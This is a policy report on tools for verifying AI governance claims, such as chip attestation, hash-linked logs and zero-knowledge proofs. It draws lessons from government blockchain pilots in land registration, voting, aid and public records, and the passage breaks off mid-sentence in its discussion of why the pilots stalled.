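# Judging Verification Tools for AI Governance: Lessons from Government Blockchain Pilots

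## What is a verification tool, and what does each kind prove?

A verification tool is a device, program or procedure that lets one party check a claim about another party's conduct without relying on the other party's word. In AI governance, the claims concern where AI chips are, what data centres run, how a developer trained a model, and where a model came from. Engineers have proposed tools for all four, and a government that wants AI rules kept has to decide which to fund, require by law, or write into an agreement with a rival. Governments earlier tried using blockchains to make records trustworthy, and those pilots, most of which have disappeared, offer some experience to draw on.

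The choice became more pressing on 28 July 2026, when leading figures at the main AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). This short statement asks the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety all signed it. An early version carried 1,171 names, and the count had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, explains that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so each wants proof that the others are slowing too.

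President Trump has so far rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and has instead signed a voluntary accord with six American companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which cites the news site Semafor.

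Auditors may be enough within a single country. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argued in its 2026 reply to the July statement that a government could enforce domestic limits through the threat of legal action, without any new technology. No such threat exists between rival states, so the IFP sees a need for technical tools there. It also judges that none of these tools is mature and that, even by optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on them.

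### Chips, training runs and models

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. During training, computers process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the model's errors. Inference uses the finished weights to produce answers. Both run on the same kinds of chip, so an outsider cannot easily tell which one a data centre is doing. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

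Some laws single out large models using a compute (computing power) threshold, a cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets one at 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 290,000 days to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips would take about 29 days. This arithmetic explains much of the interest in counting chips. A regulator who knows how many chips a developer has, and how long they ran, can calculate an upper limit on what the developer could have trained with them. That limit covers only declared compute, the chips whose existence and location the operator has disclosed to the verifier.

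Verification in AI has three separate objects: chips and their use, training runs, and models. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives an example claim for each. (Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such tools, and has an interest in their adoption.)

- **Chips and their use:** a given set of chips is doing inference and no training.
- **Training runs:** training is following code and data that the parties agreed on. Evidence for a claim of this sort, whether cryptographic or from re-running the work, goes by the name proof of training.
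- **Models:** the model now answering requests is the same one that passed certain safety evaluations. This belongs to model provenance, the record of who made a model, from which earlier model and data, and whether anyone has changed it since.

Verifying one object, such as a chip, does not verify another, such as the training run it is used for. A regulator can know where every chip is without knowing what the chips are training, and a developer that has proved every step of a training run can still serve its customers a different model.

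None of these claims is about whether a model is safe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, points out that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify, because the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough. Verifiers therefore look at what surrounds the model, especially chips. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, and according to the board, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The board also lists human audits and whistleblower protection as means of verification, and any technical tool has to compete with those.

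### Hashes, signatures and logs

Most of the proposals combine a few cryptographic parts, the simplest of which is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Even similar inputs produce hashes with no visible resemblance. The hash of the character "1" begins 6b86b273, and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, since a search would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a model's weights today, keep the weights secret, and show them to an inspector next year. If the hash of those weights matches the published one, the inspector has the same file that the developer fingerprinted. The match does not show who made the file or whether the developer ever used it.

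A digital signature ties a file to a person or a machine. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. It does not prove that the content is true or that only the rightful owner had the key.

A hash-linked log applies hashing to a whole list of records, so that each new entry's hash depends on the earlier ones and later alteration shows. The version in widest use is the Merkle tree, which takes its name from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Suppose that a data-centre operator reports every week how many AI chips it has on site, and that a regulator wants to be sure nobody edits the reports afterwards. After four weeks there are four reports, R1 to R4. The operator hashes each one, then joins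 the hashes in pairs and hashes again until a single value remains:

```
a = hash(R1)    b = hash(R2)    c = hash(R3)    d = hash(R4)

e = hash(a joined to b)         f = hash(c joined to d)

root = hash(e joined to f)
```

The operator signs the root and sends it to the regulator, who needs to keep only those 64 characters. When a dispute arises months later over week three, the operator hands over R3, d and e. The regulator hashes R3 to get c, joins c to d and hashes to get f, then joins e to f, hashes once more, and compares the result with the stored root. If a single digit of R3 had changed, c would be different, and so would f and the root. The regulator does not need to see the other three reports. Even with a million reports in the log, the operator would hand over only about twenty hashes along with the disputed report.

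The regulator can check additions to the log just as easily. When a fifth report comes in, the operator hashes it to get g, and the new root is the hash of the old root joined to g. Given g, the regulator can work out the new root from the old one and confirm that the first four reports are still in place. The RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental specification for public logs of website certificates, calls the two checks an inclusion proof, which shows that a record is in the log, and a consistency proof, which shows that the log has only grown.

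With such a log, the regulator can prove that a report has not changed since the operator sent the root. The regulator cannot prove that the operator entered every report it should have. It also cannot prove that other people see the same log, because a dishonest operator can keep two logs and send different people different roots. Such a log is usually called tamper-evident, because it reveals tampering but does not prevent it.

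In the same example, the operator moved 200 of its 1,000 chips in week three to a building the regulator doesn't know about, but still wrote "1,000 chips on site" in R3. The signature on the root is valid and every hash matches, even though the record is false. This is known as the oracle problem. A ledger can protect a record from later changes, but it doesn't establish that the record was true when someone entered it. Replacing the clerk with a sensor helps only if nobody can fool the sensor or move it to another building.

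A blockchain is a hash-linked log that several parties keep together, agreeing on new entries by a fixed procedure. Anyone may add entries to a permissionless blockchain, such as Bitcoin's, but only approved parties may add them to a permissioned one. Sharing the log adds proof that the parties accepted an entry under their procedure and that no single party has rewritten it since. It does not solve the oracle problem or make the record permanent. The members of a permissioned network can agree to replace old entries, and once most participants have left a network, whoever runs the last few machines may be able to replace them alone.

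### Chips that report on themselves

One answer to the oracle problem is to have the hardware make the entry instead of a clerk. An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or state. In a typical design, the manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip at the factory and vouches for the matching public key. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip hashes the software it has loaded, signs that hash together with the random number, and returns the signed result. The verifier checks the signature and looks for the hash on a list of approved software. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer.

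A valid attestation proves that something holding a particular chip's key has just reported that the chip is running particular software. It doesn't prove that the key is still inside the chip, and it provides no information about chips that received no attestation request.

Attestation is often combined with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. In one use described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a developer has a secret model and an evaluator has a secret set of test questions. Both inspect the testing code, the code runs inside the protected area, and each side learns the score and nothing else about the other's secret. If the protection holds, the attested result proves that the agreed code produced that score from those inputs. It does not prove that the protection held, which matters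 a great deal because in AI verification the suspect usually owns the machine and can take it apart. The Board warns that present confidential-computing chips are probably not secure against everything a state could do. It found some experts who expected chip-based verification good enough to use between states to be in production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, and others whose estimate was "total impossibility".

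### Checking a computation without trusting the machine

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything else about its inputs. A standard illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind verifier who can't tell them apart. The prover wants to show her that the colours differ without saying which ball is which. The verifier hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, a prover who can see them always answers correctly. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the verifier is almost certain that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

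Practical systems do something similar with arithmetic. Software turns the computation into a long list of equations, the prover fixes the secret values in advance with hashes or a related technique, and challenges that the prover cannot predict would expose a false step with overwhelming probability. A developer could in principle prove, without showing anyone the weights, that a model with a published hash scored 90% on a certain test. Such a proof establishes that the stated program gives the stated output when run on the inputs the prover fixed. It does not establish that the developer ran nothing else, or that those inputs are the ones in real use, so the oracle problem remains but now concerns the inputs instead of the record.

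In recomputation, the verifier picks a sample of the work that an operator has declared, runs it again on trusted machines and compares the results. Matching results are good evidence that the operator did the sampled work as declared, and much of the rest of the declared work too if the operator could not predict the sample. Recomputation does not check for undeclared work, because the sample is drawn only from what the operator declared.

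### Durable and fashionable tools

In this report, a verification tool is durable only if it is still used, maintained and relied on for decisions after its first sponsor loses interest. A blockchain land register that still has a working website is not durable if officials settle disputes from the paper file. A durable tool is not necessarily a good one, since an office can rely on a poor tool for decades.

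A tool is fashionable if an organisation adopted it mainly because the technology was in favour. Motives are harder to judge than durability, and the best outward sign of a fashionable tool is a sponsor who picked the technology first and then looked for a problem. While the blockchain pilots were still running, the US standards agency, NIST (2018), called the technology "new, hyped" and complicated in a bulletin, and warned that this combination led to bad decisions and missed opportunities. A fashionable tool can still turn out to be durable, and many sound tools never find a sponsor.

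Developers of AI verification tools could make the same mistake. Amodo admits that toolmakers need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, and that some tools would work for several rules but others for only one. Engineers are therefore building some tools before anyone has settled what they should check. Those tools may fail the first of the six tests suggested by the record of earlier schemes, which is whether the tool checks a claim that matters to a decision.

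## What happened to government blockchain pilots?

Around 2015, governments and aid agencies began testing blockchains for land titles, votes, diplomas, vouchers and aid payments. Most of these pilots ended within a few years, and at least one successful service continued only after its supplier removed the blockchain. A few are still running. The oldest is Estonian and grew out of work that Estonia made public before Bitcoin was first described.

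### What the surveys found

Nobody has a complete list of the pilots. The overall record rests on four surveys from 2018 to 2023, which used quite different samples.

In 2018 John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, who evaluate aid projects, searched the internet for development projects that used a blockchain and found 43, many with grand claims about results. When they looked for those results, they found "no documentation or evidence of the results blockchain was purported to have achieved", as quoted in *Blockchain Use Case Failure* (Vota, 2018). They also emailed, phoned and visited several blockchain firms, and none would share data.

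The press overstated this finding. Vota's headline was "Zero Impact Found", and TechCentral.ie's *Blockchain* reported that purported success stories had turned out to be failures. Burg objected in a comment under Vota's article that he and his colleagues "did not debunk anything" and had only wanted to show how to handle gaps in knowledge when planning a project. His objection is fair, because an internet search can't distinguish a project that failed from one that worked but published nothing. Vota's article also omits the names of the 43 projects, as another commenter pointed out, so its readers could not repeat the search. The search did show that suppliers were selling blockchains for their transparency while keeping their own results private. FinDev Gateway's *Closing the “Blockchain for Development” Evidence Gap* (2018) similarly reports that start-ups were quick to publicise successful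 pilots but often gave no figures to support them.

The second survey, *Blockchain for digital government* (Allessie, Sobolewski and Vaccari, 2019), looked at fewer projects in more depth. Written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, it examined seven of the most advanced European projects, including Georgia's land register, Sweden's property sales and a voucher scheme in the Dutch city of Groningen. The study concluded that the projects had brought incremental improvements but had not transformed how governments work. Since these were pioneering projects, the results should have made the technology look better than a typical sample would.

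A year later, the OECD published a wider review, *The uncertain promise of blockchain for government*. Lindman, Berryhill and colleagues (2020) went through the research, consulted officials from about a dozen countries and wrote up eight cases. They judged that, after hundreds of pilots, blockchain had had "minimal impact on the public sector so far". They had expected to find well-documented services with plenty of users, but mostly found pilots that "had fizzled out or were struggling". They ended by asking readers to write in with any successes they had missed.

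Lindman and colleagues call their evidence early and often anecdotal, and they chose the eight cases as illustrations, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. They also defined a blockchain pilot loosely. One of the eight, a local digital currency in Tel Aviv, ran on an ordinary central server from its launch in May 2019 until the company withdrew it four months later. The company had only said that it planned to move to a blockchain. Lindman and colleagues were, if anything, lenient on individual projects, so their gloomy overall verdict didn't come from a wish to find fault. For example, they call blockchain "vital" to a scholarship system in the Indian state of Karnataka, but accept in the same passage that a similar system could work without a blockchain.

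The most favourable of the four surveys is Frontier Tech Hub's *Blockchain for International Development and Humanitarian Use Cases* (2023), which the UK government funded. Impact Plus, a firm, studied fifteen pilots in areas such as supply chains, land records and aid payments, and compared them on ten possible benefits of using a blockchain. Trust was rated highest, and speed, decentralisation and the ability to trace goods or money were also rated well. But these ratings are mostly the opinions of people who were running the projects. The researchers interviewed staff from ten of the fifteen pilots and got survey answers from six. For a project to protect forest land rights in Ghana, the only source they listed was its funding application. Frontier Tech Hub, which commissioned the study, had funded more than half of the pilots (nine according to the text, eight according to its list).

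The study still has some value, because project staff know things that outsiders don't. These staff warned others to expect delays and cost overruns, and the study ends with a caution against using blockchain for its own sake. It is good evidence of what practitioners hoped for and found difficult, but weak evidence that the benefits arrived.

The Joint Research Centre later compiled a much larger inventory, of 167 uses of blockchain by European governments. The standards project StandICT.eu summarises its findings as "an overall positive trend", but says many steps remain before the technology solves real problems. Such an inventory shows that officials were still starting projects, but finding out how projects ended requires following them individually.

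### Land registers

Land registration was the most popular early use. In many countries a corrupt or careless official can change the record of who owns a house, so a record that nobody can alter unnoticed sounds like the solution.

Honduras was among the first governments to attempt a blockchain pilot. In May 2015 the American start-up Factom said it would build a permanent land-title record for the Honduran government with a partner firm, Epigraph. By December Factom's president, Peter Kirby, was writing that the project had stalled. The project never produced a working register, but articles about blockchain and land rights kept citing Honduras for years.

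Georgia got much further. In 2016 its National Agency of Public Registry, which keeps the land register, signed an agreement with Bitfury, a company best known for Bitcoin mining. From 2017 the agency's software hashed each title document and recorded the hash on a small private blockchain. Bitfury's software regularly hashed that blockchain and recorded the result on the Bitcoin blockchain. Owners could then check that a title document matched the one the agency had registered. By 2018 the system reportedly covered about 1.5 million titles. The agency's ordinary database remained the register throughout.

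It is unclear what later happened to that seal. Rahimova (2025), in *Georgia signs MoU with Hedera to explore blockchain use in public registry*, reports that on 1 December 2025 the Georgian justice ministry announced an agreement with a different blockchain platform, Hedera, to explore moving the registry's data to a blockchain. A week later, in *A new concept for transferring data to the blockchain network* (2025), the National Agency of Public Registry announced a joint working group and promised that property rights would become "even more secure". The announcement does not mention the Bitfury system. That system has probably fallen out of use, or at least out of favour, since the agency would have had little reason to present the idea as new if the system were still doing useful work for 1.5 million titles.

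Meanwhile the same agency has modernised property sales by other means. *Groundbreaking Smart Contracts in Land Registration* (Jashiashvili and Grigolia, 2026), written by two of its staff, describes a platform on which buyer and seller complete a sale remotely. Software checks their faces against their identity documents, and the platform handles the contract, registration and payment together. In the first sale, on 6 November 2024, a property in Tbilisi sold for 440,000 lari, with one party in Sweden and the other in Georgia. "Smart contract" usually means a program that runs on a blockchain, but in their summary Jashiashvili and Grigolia credit the identity checks and the joined-up process, and don't mention a blockchain.

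Sweden's project aimed more to speed up property sales than to prevent fraud. A sale there involves many parties and steps, and registering the transfer could take up to six months. From 2017 the land authority, Lantmäteriet, worked with a group of companies on a permissioned blockchain that would show every party the same record of a sale's progress. Kairos, a consultancy on the project, claimed possible savings of up to €100 million. The group built a pilot that could transfer a property, then suspended the project in 2018–2019. The partners had promised only a pilot, so Lindman and colleagues describe the project as having gone to plan. But the savings depended on a national service, which nobody went on to build. The project also ran into legal questions about digital signatures and privacy.

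In the United States, the office that recorded property deeds for Cook County, which includes Chicago, began a trial with the start-up Velox.RE in late 2016. The trial aimed to represent a property by a token on the Bitcoin blockchain, so that sending the token would accompany the transfer of the deed. The office published its final report in May 2017 and kept its conventional register. In December 2020 the county abolished the office and gave its duties to the county clerk. Bermuda's government also talked in 2017 about putting property deeds on a blockchain, but the plan seems not to have gone beyond the announcement.

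### Voting by phone in West Virginia

Voatz, a Boston company founded in 2016, makes an app for voting by mobile phone. Voters prove who they are with biometric checks, and the company stores their votes on servers running a permissioned blockchain. West Virginia offered the app to soldiers and other citizens abroad, first in two counties in the primary of May 2018 and more widely in November, when 144 people in 31 countries used it. Lindman and colleagues report that Voatz had taken part in more than 60 election pilots by 2020, most with a few hundred voters each.

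Security researchers had complained for some time that Voatz would not let outsiders examine its system properly. In February 2020, Michael Specter, James Koppel and Daniel Weitzner of MIT published *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*. They had reverse-engineered the Android app and written their own stand-in for the company's server. They found that someone who controlled a voter's phone could change the vote before it left the phone, and that someone who controlled the server could change it on arrival. The ledger could therefore at best preserve whatever vote the server passed on to it. A person watching the network might also be able to work out the choice from the size of the encrypted message. The researchers saw no sign that the app itself checked anything against a blockchain.

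Voatz replied that the researchers had used an old version of the app and had never connected to its real servers. This was a reasonable objection to some of their claims about the server. But Trail of Bits, a security firm hired by Voatz and one of its backers, had access to the company's own code and confirmed the main weaknesses in March 2020. By then West Virginia had chosen a different supplier for its May primary. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting security flaws, also dropped Voatz as a client.

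Nobody has shown that anyone altered a vote in West Virginia. The pilots were so small that an attacker would have had little reason to try, so their smooth running was poor evidence that the app was safe.

### Aid, vouchers and certificates

The best-known humanitarian project is Building Blocks, which the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, first tried with about a hundred people in Pakistan in January 2017. That May it moved to a refugee camp in Jordan with about 10,000 people. Refugees pay for food at the camp's supermarket by looking into an iris scanner. The system finds the person's account, deducts the price and records the purchase, and the WFP later pays the shop in one sum. The agency saves most of the bank fees because the money no longer passes through a bank account for each refugee.

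Critics doubted that the WFP's system needed a blockchain. Vota cites the writer David Gerard, who found that it was a private version of Ethereum, a well-known blockchain platform, with only one organisation on it. Vota called it "a cluster of four redundant databases". He was right about the early system, since its only member had nobody else to agree with about new entries, and the savings on bank fees came from keeping accounts centrally. The WFP later added other organisations, starting with UN Women, and extended the system to refugees in Bangladesh. By the early 2020s about a million people were receiving aid through it. In Ukraine, from 2022, aid organisations used it to check whether a family was already getting the same help from someone else. A shared record is clearly useful for this, because the organisations don't all want to hand their lists to one member of the group. The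 system probably reached more people in need than any other blockchain pilot by a public body, although the blockchain contributed little in the first years.

Groningen's voucher scheme also lasted, but without the blockchain. The Stadjerspas, or city pass, gives people on low incomes discounts on things like sport and culture. The user shows a code on a phone, the shop or club scans it, and the system checks that the voucher is valid and unused. In the first version, a program on a permissioned blockchain did the checking. By 2020 the scheme had more than 20,000 registered users, who cashed over 4,000 vouchers a month. As it grew, the supplier replaced large parts of the system with a conventional database. The city did not ask for a blockchain when it invited new bids, and the next supplier didn't use one.

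Lindman and colleagues discuss this case under the heading "Success despite blockchain", but they also count it as a blockchain success because the service ran on a blockchain for about three years. The improvement for residents was having vouchers on their phones. The city tried five other blockchain ideas between 2016 and 2019, including one for counting votes and one for sharing parking rights, but none reached a wider public.

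Academic certificates have done somewhat better. In 2017, Malta's education ministry began working with a standard called Blockcerts, in which a university sends a diploma to the graduate's phone and puts the diploma's hash on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's. An employer can then check the diploma without contacting the university. Universities in several other countries adopted the same or similar systems. Singapore's version, OpenCerts, included 18 local institutions. These systems still depend on someone to confirm that the issuer is a real university. Most universities also already have a way of confirming degrees, so they have little reason to pay for another.

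Karnataka's scholarship system reached the largest scale. It opened in November 2019, and by March 2020 it held 1.35 million certified documents, which officials had used to pay out $260 million in scholarships. Students had a strong reason to sign up because the money depended on it, so these numbers do not show whether the blockchain helped. In Sweden, about 1,000 people in 2020 used a system that lets unemployed people prove their status to the insurer Axa without a monthly visit to the job centre.

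### Estonia's hashes

Supporters cite Estonia most often, and it is their strongest example. After large cyberattacks in 2007, the government worried that an insider could alter official records unnoticed. It wanted to be able to check at any time that a record was still as its officials had left it. It adopted KSI, a service from the Estonian company Guardtime, and the succession register, which deals with wills and inheritance, began using it in 2012.

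An agency's software hashes a record and sends only the hash to KSI, which stores no records. Every second the service combines the hashes it has received into a Merkle tree, adds the root to a hash-linked log, and sends the agency an inclusion proof for its record. From time to time Guardtime prints a hash of the whole log in a newspaper, where even Guardtime can't change it.

This service is narrow, since it does not solve the oracle problem and cannot restore an altered record. Estonian officials are careful to call their systems "blockchain-backed", and by the definitions used here KSI is closer to a hash-linked log with a public witness than to a ledger run by several equal parties. In 2020 Lindman and colleagues found that KSI protected the health, property, business and succession registers and the digital court system. For some of these, it was the only guarantee that nobody had changed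 the data, while others had additional safeguards.

KSI's eight years of use by several state agencies is far more than most pilots achieved, and Estonia's official e-government website continued to list it in the years that followed. How much depends on KSI is harder to determine. The OECD case study includes no example of a failed check exposing tampering, which could mean that the service deters people, that nobody tried, or that officials seldom run the check.

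KSI often gets credit for other Estonian successes. *Blockchain from Public Administration Perspective* (Jalakas, 2018), a master's thesis based partly on interviews with Estonian officials, found a general benefit from blockchain across the state but called its use within a single organisation "still vague". Most of that general benefit came from X-Road, the network Estonian agencies use to exchange data. The thesis treats X-Road as a blockchain, but it isn't one, as the institute that develops it has said publicly. X-Road does use digital signatures and time-stamped logs, which may explain the confusion. Without X-Road, Estonia's blockchain record consists of KSI, which is useful but does much less than its reputation suggests.

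### The European Union's network

The European Blockchain Services Infrastructure (EBSI) is the largest attempt by governments to build a shared blockchain for public services. According to the European Commission, 29 countries and the Commission set up the project in 2018. It is meant, for example, to let a university in Spain verify a Greek diploma without contacting the university that issued it. Independent organisations in different countries each run a node, a computer that holds a full copy of the ledger, and must accept common rules before joining.

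Six years later, the EU's blockchain network was still a pilot, as Biometric Update's *EU’s blockchain moves under new consortium* reported in June 2024. The European Commission had just created a body, EUROPEUM-EDIC, through which member states would run the network. Nine countries founded it, and Poland and Spain joined later. Its director started work only in October 2025. The Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026) states that the handover was complete by the end of March 2026 and that the network would move from testing to real use in the second quarter.

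EBSI's production network now exists. *A secure, sovereign and resilient digital infrastructure for Europe* lists 20 production nodes and dates the technical launch to 2026. EBSI (2026) then scheduled a "business launch" for 22 October to bring in organisations that want to build services on the network. Neither page gives the number of users or of documents checked. The Commission's report lists the move "from pilots to actual implementation" among future aims.

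EBSI has already lasted longer than most pilots from its time, and it survived a change of operator, which is when such projects often end. But public money and a legal mandate can keep a network running without users. Eight years after EBSI began, there is still no public evidence that many people rely on it. It has been in production for only months, though, so it would be unfair to call that a failure yet.

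### What governments have launched since 2025

Governments are still interested in blockchain. On 28 August 2025 the US Commerce Department published a hash of its latest gross domestic product (GDP) figures on nine public blockchains, including Bitcoin and Ethereum. It also published the headline growth rate on some of them. Anyone can use the hash to check that a copy of the release matches the original, but not whether the growth estimate is accurate. The department kept publishing its statistics in the usual way, so nobody has to use the blockchain entries. The design is similar to the one Georgia used for its land titles in 2017.

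Governments are also trying blockchain for property records again. In May 2025 the start-up Balcony announced a five-year agreement with Bergen County, New Jersey, to put about 370,000 property deeds on a blockchain called Avalanche. That same month, Dubai's land department began a pilot that lets investors buy small shares in a property and records who owns them on a blockchain.

Governments have also used blockchains to borrow. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Launches Europe’s 1st Blockchain Sovereign Bond* (2026) reports a launch that Luxembourg's finance ministry announced on 7 October. Whether it was Europe's first depends on definitions, since Slovenia sold a €30 million digital bond in 2024. Bonds suit the technology better than land does because a bond can exist entirely as a ledger entry, while land exists physically regardless of what is recorded.

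These projects are too new to judge by whether they last. The table lists the main cases and, where a project's status in 2026 is uncertain, gives the date of its last known status.

| Case | Promise | What was built | State in 2026, or last known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras, land titles (2015) | A permanent record of who owns land | No working register | Stalled by December 2015 |
| Georgia, land titles (2016) | Titles that nobody can secretly alter | Hashes of about 1.5 million titles, anchored in Bitcoin | Fate unclear; new talks with Hedera since December 2025 |
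| Sweden, property sales (2017) | Faster sales, saving up to €100 million | A pilot able to transfer a property | Suspended in 2018–2019 |
| Cook County, deeds (2016) | Property transfer by token | A trial alongside the normal register | Ended in 2017 |
| Bermuda, deeds (2017) | A deeds register on a blockchain | Apparently nothing | No known working register |
| West Virginia, Voatz (2018) | Secure voting by phone from abroad | An app that 144 people used in November 2018 | Dropped by the state in 2020 |
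| WFP, Building Blocks (2017) | Cheaper and better coordinated aid | A payment system, later shared between agencies | About a million users in the early 2020s |
| Groningen, city pass (2016) | Discounts without voucher fraud | A phone voucher with over 20,000 registered users | Running in 2020, without a blockchain |
| Karnataka, scholarships (2019) | Certificates that students can reuse | A store of 1.35 million certified documents | In use in March 2020 |
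| Estonia, KSI (2012) | Proof that nobody has altered state records | Hashes of records in a hash-linked log | Protecting several state registers in 2020 and still officially listed later |
| EU, EBSI (2018) | Documents that any member state can verify | A network with 20 production nodes | In production since 2026; no published user numbers |
| US Commerce Department, GDP data (2025) | Official figures that anyone can authenticate | Hashes on nine public blockchains | Published in August 2025; too new to judge |

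## Why did most of the pilots stall?

People who studied or ran the pilots have offered six main explanations: the ledgers had no way to check whether entries were true (the oracle problem); a trusted operator was already keeping the records; the new entries had no legal force; established organisations had no reason to join; nobody had budgeted for upkeep; or the technology was too young. Several of these can apply to the same project, and following one land sale through a blockchain register helps to separate them.

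### One land sale, step by step

Suppose Maria sells her house to David in a country whose land agency keeps the official register. The agency has set up a permissioned blockchain with the country's banks, notaries and surveyors.

The sale starts with an identity check. A notary compares Maria's face with her identity card and confirms that her signing key is hers. An impostor with a good forgery can pass this check, and so can a relative who has copied the key from her phone. Every later signature will then be valid. The notary can cancel the key after someone discovers the fraud, but that doesn't undo a completed sale.

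Next, a surveyor measures the plot. If he places a 20-metre boundary two metres too far east, David's new plot includes 40 square metres of the neighbour's garden. An ordinary database can check whether the coordinates overlap with another registered plot just as well as a blockchain can, but no software can check where the fence stands. Correcting the mistake takes a new survey and either the neighbour's agreement or a court ruling.

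Maria and David then sign the contract, and a program on the blockchain holds David's money until the title is transferred to him. The program can confirm that the signatures are valid and the money is there. But it has no information about Maria's brother, who inherited half the house and never registered his share, and only a court can settle his claim.

Finally, an official at the land agency approves the entry. A corrupt official could knowingly approve a fraudulent sale or leave out a mortgage, and the other members of the network would see a properly signed entry and accept it. The ledger becomes useful only after this step, because nobody at the agency can then backdate or delete the entry without the other members noticing.

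Two years later the brother sues and wins. The agency adds an entry that overrides the old one, which stays in the ledger as history. If the designers had given the keyholder sole control of the title, David could refuse to sign, and somebody would need the power to overrule him. Public blockchains need corrections far less often than a land register would, but even they have needed such a power. Ferreira's *The Myths of Blockchain Governance* recounts how a thief took about $50 million from an investment fund on Ethereum in 2016, and the leading developers organised a change to the ledger that returned the money.

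The official register and the courts still determine what David owns. The blockchain only protects the record against later tampering and provides spare copies if the agency's own computers fail. The agency could guard against tampering more cheaply by publishing the root of a signed hash-linked log, without asking any bank to run a server.

Graglia and Mellon rank uses of blockchain in land registration from level 0, no integration, to level 8. At level 1 the registry only records information on a blockchain, at level 4 the blockchain becomes the registry, and at level 7 owners trade directly with each other. Georgia's hashes belong at level 1 and Sweden's shared view of a sale at about level 2. The promises that made blockchain land registers famous mostly concerned level 4 and above. The Dutch land registry was studying whether to put its open data sets on a blockchain so that users could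 see that the data came from the registry (European Land Registry Association, ELRA, 2017), a more modest aim that a digital signature would also achieve.

### Did these projects need a blockchain?

Two computer scientists at ETH Zurich, Wüst and Gervais, in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, published a flow chart in 2017 for answering this question. It has six steps:

1. Does the system need to store data? If not, it doesn't need a blockchain.
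2. Does more than one party write to it? If not, use an ordinary database.
3. Is there a trusted third party that is always online? If so, use a database that it runs.
4. Are all the writers known? If not, use a permissionless blockchain.
5. Are all the writers trusted? If so, use a shared database.
6. Does the public need to check the records? If so, use a permissioned blockchain that anyone can read. If not, use a private one.

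If only the land agency writes to the register, the chart rules out a blockchain for Maria's sale at step 2. If banks and notaries write to it too, the chart rules one out at step 3, because everyone already relies on the agency. The chart recommends a permissioned blockchain only if people distrust the agency, which was often the reason for proposing a blockchain. But the distrusted officials still make the entries. Wüst and Gervais describe the same problem in supply chains, where a person or machine has to register that goods have arrived. If the other participants distrust whoever controls that entry, the ledger can't help them, and if all the writers are trusted, a shared database is enough.

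This argument is slightly too simple. People may trust today's clerk to record a sale honestly but worry that a later official will alter the record. Estonia adopted KSI for that reason, but the flow chart sends any system with a single writer to a plain database at step 2, before the question about public checking, so it has no place for such a log. Gerard (2018), in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, a reply to the paper, recommended reading it but thought Wüst and Gervais too optimistic about blockchains.

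Lindman and colleagues use a shorter checklist, which the consultancy Deloitte first devised for technologies such as AI. A blockchain is viable if the service would work with it, valuable if it brings clear benefits, and vital if the service could not exist without it. For land sales, a blockchain is viable, as the Swedish pilot showed, and may be valuable, but it is hardly vital, since people everywhere buy and sell houses without one. Pisa and Juden (2017), in *Blockchain and Economic Development*, had already described the uses they examined in aid and development as generally "useful but not essential".

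If a service doesn't need its blockchain, the organisation running it can drop the blockchain and keep the service whenever the blockchain becomes a nuisance. Many inessential tools stay in use, however, because they are cheaper or more convenient.

### How well does each explanation fit?

The oracle problem helps explain why blockchains failed to stop land fraud, but it is a weaker explanation for why the pilots closed. Paper registers and ordinary databases have the same weakness, and many have lasted for generations because officials and courts correct them. But the problem removed blockchain's main selling point. Pisa and Juden concluded that governments first had to build reliable land registries, which they had often resisted. A government with a reliable registry has less need for a blockchain.

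The presence of a trusted operator explains more of the pilots' outcomes, including in Groningen, where the vouchers continued without the blockchain. If one agency can run a database for everyone, a shared ledger adds cost and complexity. Lindman and colleagues also found that most users neither know nor care what technology is behind a service.

Legal force matters especially for land. The economist Arruñada treats contracts and trade in property rights as separate problems for blockchains. The contract binds only Maria and David, but David's ownership also has to bind the brother, the neighbour and the bank, which requires law. Sweden's legal obstacles included mandatory paper copies, and the EU's new privacy rules arrived halfway through the Swedish project. Legislators can change such rules if they want a service badly enough, so an obstacle that nobody removes may also be a sign of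 weak demand.

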